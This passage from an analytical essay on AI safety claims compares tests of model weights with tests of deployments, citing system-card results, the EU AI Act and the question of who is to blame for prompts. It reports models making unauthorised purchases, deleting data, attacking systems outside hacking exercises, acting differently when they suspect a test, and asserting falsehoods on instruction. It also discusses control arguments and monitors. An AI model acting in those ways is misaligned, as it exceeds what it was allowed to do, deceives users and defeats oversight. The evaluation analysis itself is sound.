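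The idea of a common mode failure, which comes from downstream safety, helps explain why upstream and downstream work are both necessary. In a common mode failure, several systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they use the same software design. If training has left a model prone to push warranties, every company that uses the weights may have the problem at once, and each downstream team might mistake it for a local fault. Only someone who compares deployments, or tests the weights in many of them, is likely to recognise the common cause.

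The other idea is the safety of the intended function, which is whether a system is safe when it works exactly as planned. Suppose the retailer's assistant follows its prompt perfectly and sells the woman a warranty she doesn't need. No component has failed, and the assistant would pass tests of whether it follows instructions. Any fault is in what the retailer meant it to do.

### What developers say they tested

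Developers publish their test results in system cards, which now often state which configuration of a model each test used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two have the same weights but different safeguards. Anthropic tests Mythos to measure what the underlying model can do and Fable to measure what ordinary users will get, and notes throughout which one it tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra also specify the configurations tested.

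| Test | What the model ran with |
|---|---|
| Astra: respecting restrictions on its work | No system-level safeguards |
| Astra: reporting honestly on coding tasks | No standard developer prompt, although all of OpenAI's own products include one |
| Astra: office tasks such as email and purchases | First without, then with, a policy telling it when to ask for confirmation |
| Astra: coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff | The real coding scaffold and its system prompt, with simulated tools |
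| Mythos 5.1: harmful requests | First without, then with, the system prompt of Anthropic's claude.ai |
| Opus 5.5: malicious requests to agents | None of the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production |

Removing the safeguards is a sensible way to study the weights, since a filter could hide a bad habit. But the result doesn't describe what most customers will encounter. It doesn't describe "the model alone" either, because a model without safeguards still runs with some prompt and some tools.

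OpenAI's office tasks show how much one instruction can matter. The confirmation policy, which users get by default, tells the model when to pause for approval. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a leak of private data, in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it. Astra's rates were 3.4% without it and 3.0% with it. The change of weights from Sol to Astra therefore seems to reduce the rate by about 15 percentage points for a company that leaves the policy out, but only 5 for one that includes it. These tasks were deliberately difficult, so the figures are not estimates of how often the models fail in ordinary work.

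The coding test comes closest to measuring an average over a stated mix. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had Astra replace the final turn of each conversation. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without approval, in 34 of them (0.063%), compared with 73 (0.135%) for Sol. OpenAI cautions that these figures reflect its internal use better than its customers' use, because customers do different work. As in the example of overnight reordering, a customer who mostly ran the riskiest kind of job could see a much higher rate from the same weights.

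A result of zero can also depend on the scenario. OpenAI gave the models very difficult hacking exercises and planted a tempting shortcut through a system they had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. But UK AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI had warned that its result didn't show that Astra would respect every boundary. Astra often considered that UK AISI's environment might be simulated, so it isn't clear how Astra would behave in a real one.

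Anthropic has also inferred how one configuration would behave from tests of another. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported a low level of misaligned behaviour in tests of Mythos 5 and concluded that Fable 5's would be similar because both use the same underlying model. This reasoning assumes only that Fable 5's extra safeguards don't make the model's behaviour worse, so it doesn't depend on Lewis's similar principle that duplicates must have the same dispositions. The assumption is plausible for a filter that only blocks dangerous requests, but would be less so for a safeguard that rewrote the prompt or handed the conversation to another model.

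Inferences from one prompt to another are riskier. In the system card for the same pair of models, Anthropic says that it largely dealt with several problems, including some in child safety, by updating claude.ai's system prompt, and that it is working on fixing them through training in later releases. A claim that these problems are fixed would therefore be largely true of claude.ai but not yet of the weights. A company that builds a homework assistant on those weights with its own prompt wouldn't automatically get the fix.

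Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates two such claims. The first is that severe misalignment is "very unlikely" to exist unnoticed across a wide range of inputs. For severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, Anthropic claims only that the expected harm is low. This difference is appropriate because ordinary testing has a good chance of finding a pervasive fault, but nobody can test every context. Anthropic therefore has to rely partly on how often harm would occur and how bad it would be. It lists as a limitation of the report that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

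All of these tests could mislead if models behave differently when they recognise a test. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's examination of the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2, which found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, so readers can't tell how to adjust the failure rates. If Mythos behaves better in tests, the audit is evidence about a class of contexts that leaves out the deployments people care about.

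### Who answers for a goal in a prompt

The law sometimes has to distinguish a model from its deployment too. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats an AI model as a component that becomes an AI system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. It defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to do many tasks and fit into many products. The provider must document such a model, and must also evaluate it and reduce its risks if it could cause large-scale harm. The rules for a system depend mostly on its use, so a tool for screening job applicants has to meet stricter requirements than a shopping assistant, even if both run on the same weights.

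The Act's duties for systems correspond roughly to the claim about one deployment. Its duties for models are closer to claims about a class of deployments, because a model's provider can't know every product its customers will build. In the European Economic Area, for example, Anthropic names its Irish company as the provider of its general-purpose models. If the retailer builds an assistant on one of these models and offers it under its own name, the retailer would normally count as the provider of that system.

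This division leaves open who should answer for a goal that the retailer's prompt supplied and the developer's weights carried out. *Prompt Governance?* reports that deployers can use system prompts to make a model pursue malicious aims, but also that models often don't behave as the authors of prompts expect. It therefore helps to distinguish three cases:

- The retailer tells the assistant to lie about how often washing machines break, and it does. The retailer is mainly to blame, since it chose the goal. The developer shares the blame if it had promised that the model would refuse, or could easily have trained it to.
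- The retailer asks only for more sales, and the assistant starts lying without being told to. The retailer didn't ask for lies, but it could have tested the assistant before letting customers use it. The developer is more to blame than in the first case, because the dishonest means came from how the weights respond to an ordinary commercial instruction.
- The consumers' association tells its assistant to serve only the customer, and the assistant becomes more commercial, as GPT-5.1 did in the flight experiment. The association supplied a good goal. It can be at fault only for failing to check the result, while the developer may be the only one able to correct it.

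The first case is realistic. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 more willing than its recent models to follow system prompts that tell it to assert something it knows to be false, when it judges the harm to be low. A deployer who relied on the model's honesty to keep its marketing department from making false claims through it would need to know this.

When several people could have prevented a harm, one approach is to hold responsible whoever could have done so with the least effort or expense. Narayanan and Kapoor mention this principle in proposing that anyone who hosts a model should have to monitor and report misuse. The principle favours holding the developer responsible for faults that recur across many deployments, since one correction to the weights can replace hundreds of corrections to prompts. If a retailer wrote the goal into its own prompt, the principle favours holding the retailer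 responsible, since it can delete the sentence.

### What a developer of downloadable weights can claim

A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can watch how people use the model, change the default prompt and stop serving a customer. It loses these powers once it publishes the weights. It may not know how many people use the model for overnight reordering, so it can't say what the average failure rate is in actual use. It can still publish the rate for a specified mix of contexts, and other people can check that rate by running the same weights in the same contexts.

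Claims that depend on safeguards are more fragile, because a model can be deployed without them. McDermid and colleagues discuss a scheme, proposed by others, with four kinds of argument that an advanced model is safe. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model couldn't cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. In a control argument, the claim is that existing measures would prevent one, and in a trustworthiness argument, it is that the model could cause one but won't. A deference argument relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers that the model is safe. If the control measures are a filter and a monitoring team, a company that downloads only the weights doesn't get them. The developer then has to rely on the other kinds of argument for that company, and inability and trustworthiness arguments both require a claim about every realistic context.

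A claim about the published weights, θ, may also fail to hold after further training. A retailer that trains them on its own sales conversations is running different weights, θ′, and the experiments on insecure code showed that even narrow training can change behaviour in unrelated situations. The developer could test a sample of likely modifications and report how well the model's good behaviour persisted, but nobody can test them all in advance.

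A useful claim about downloadable weights would therefore specify the exact file, the prompts, tools and tasks used in the tests, and whether a filter was running. For example, a developer might write, "With this file, this system prompt and no filter, the model made an unauthorised purchase in 12 of 10,000 simulated orders." The retailer could repeat the test with its own prompt before giving the assistant a payment tool. If it found 400 unauthorised purchases instead of 12, the developer's claim would still be true, but the retailer would know not to connect the tool.
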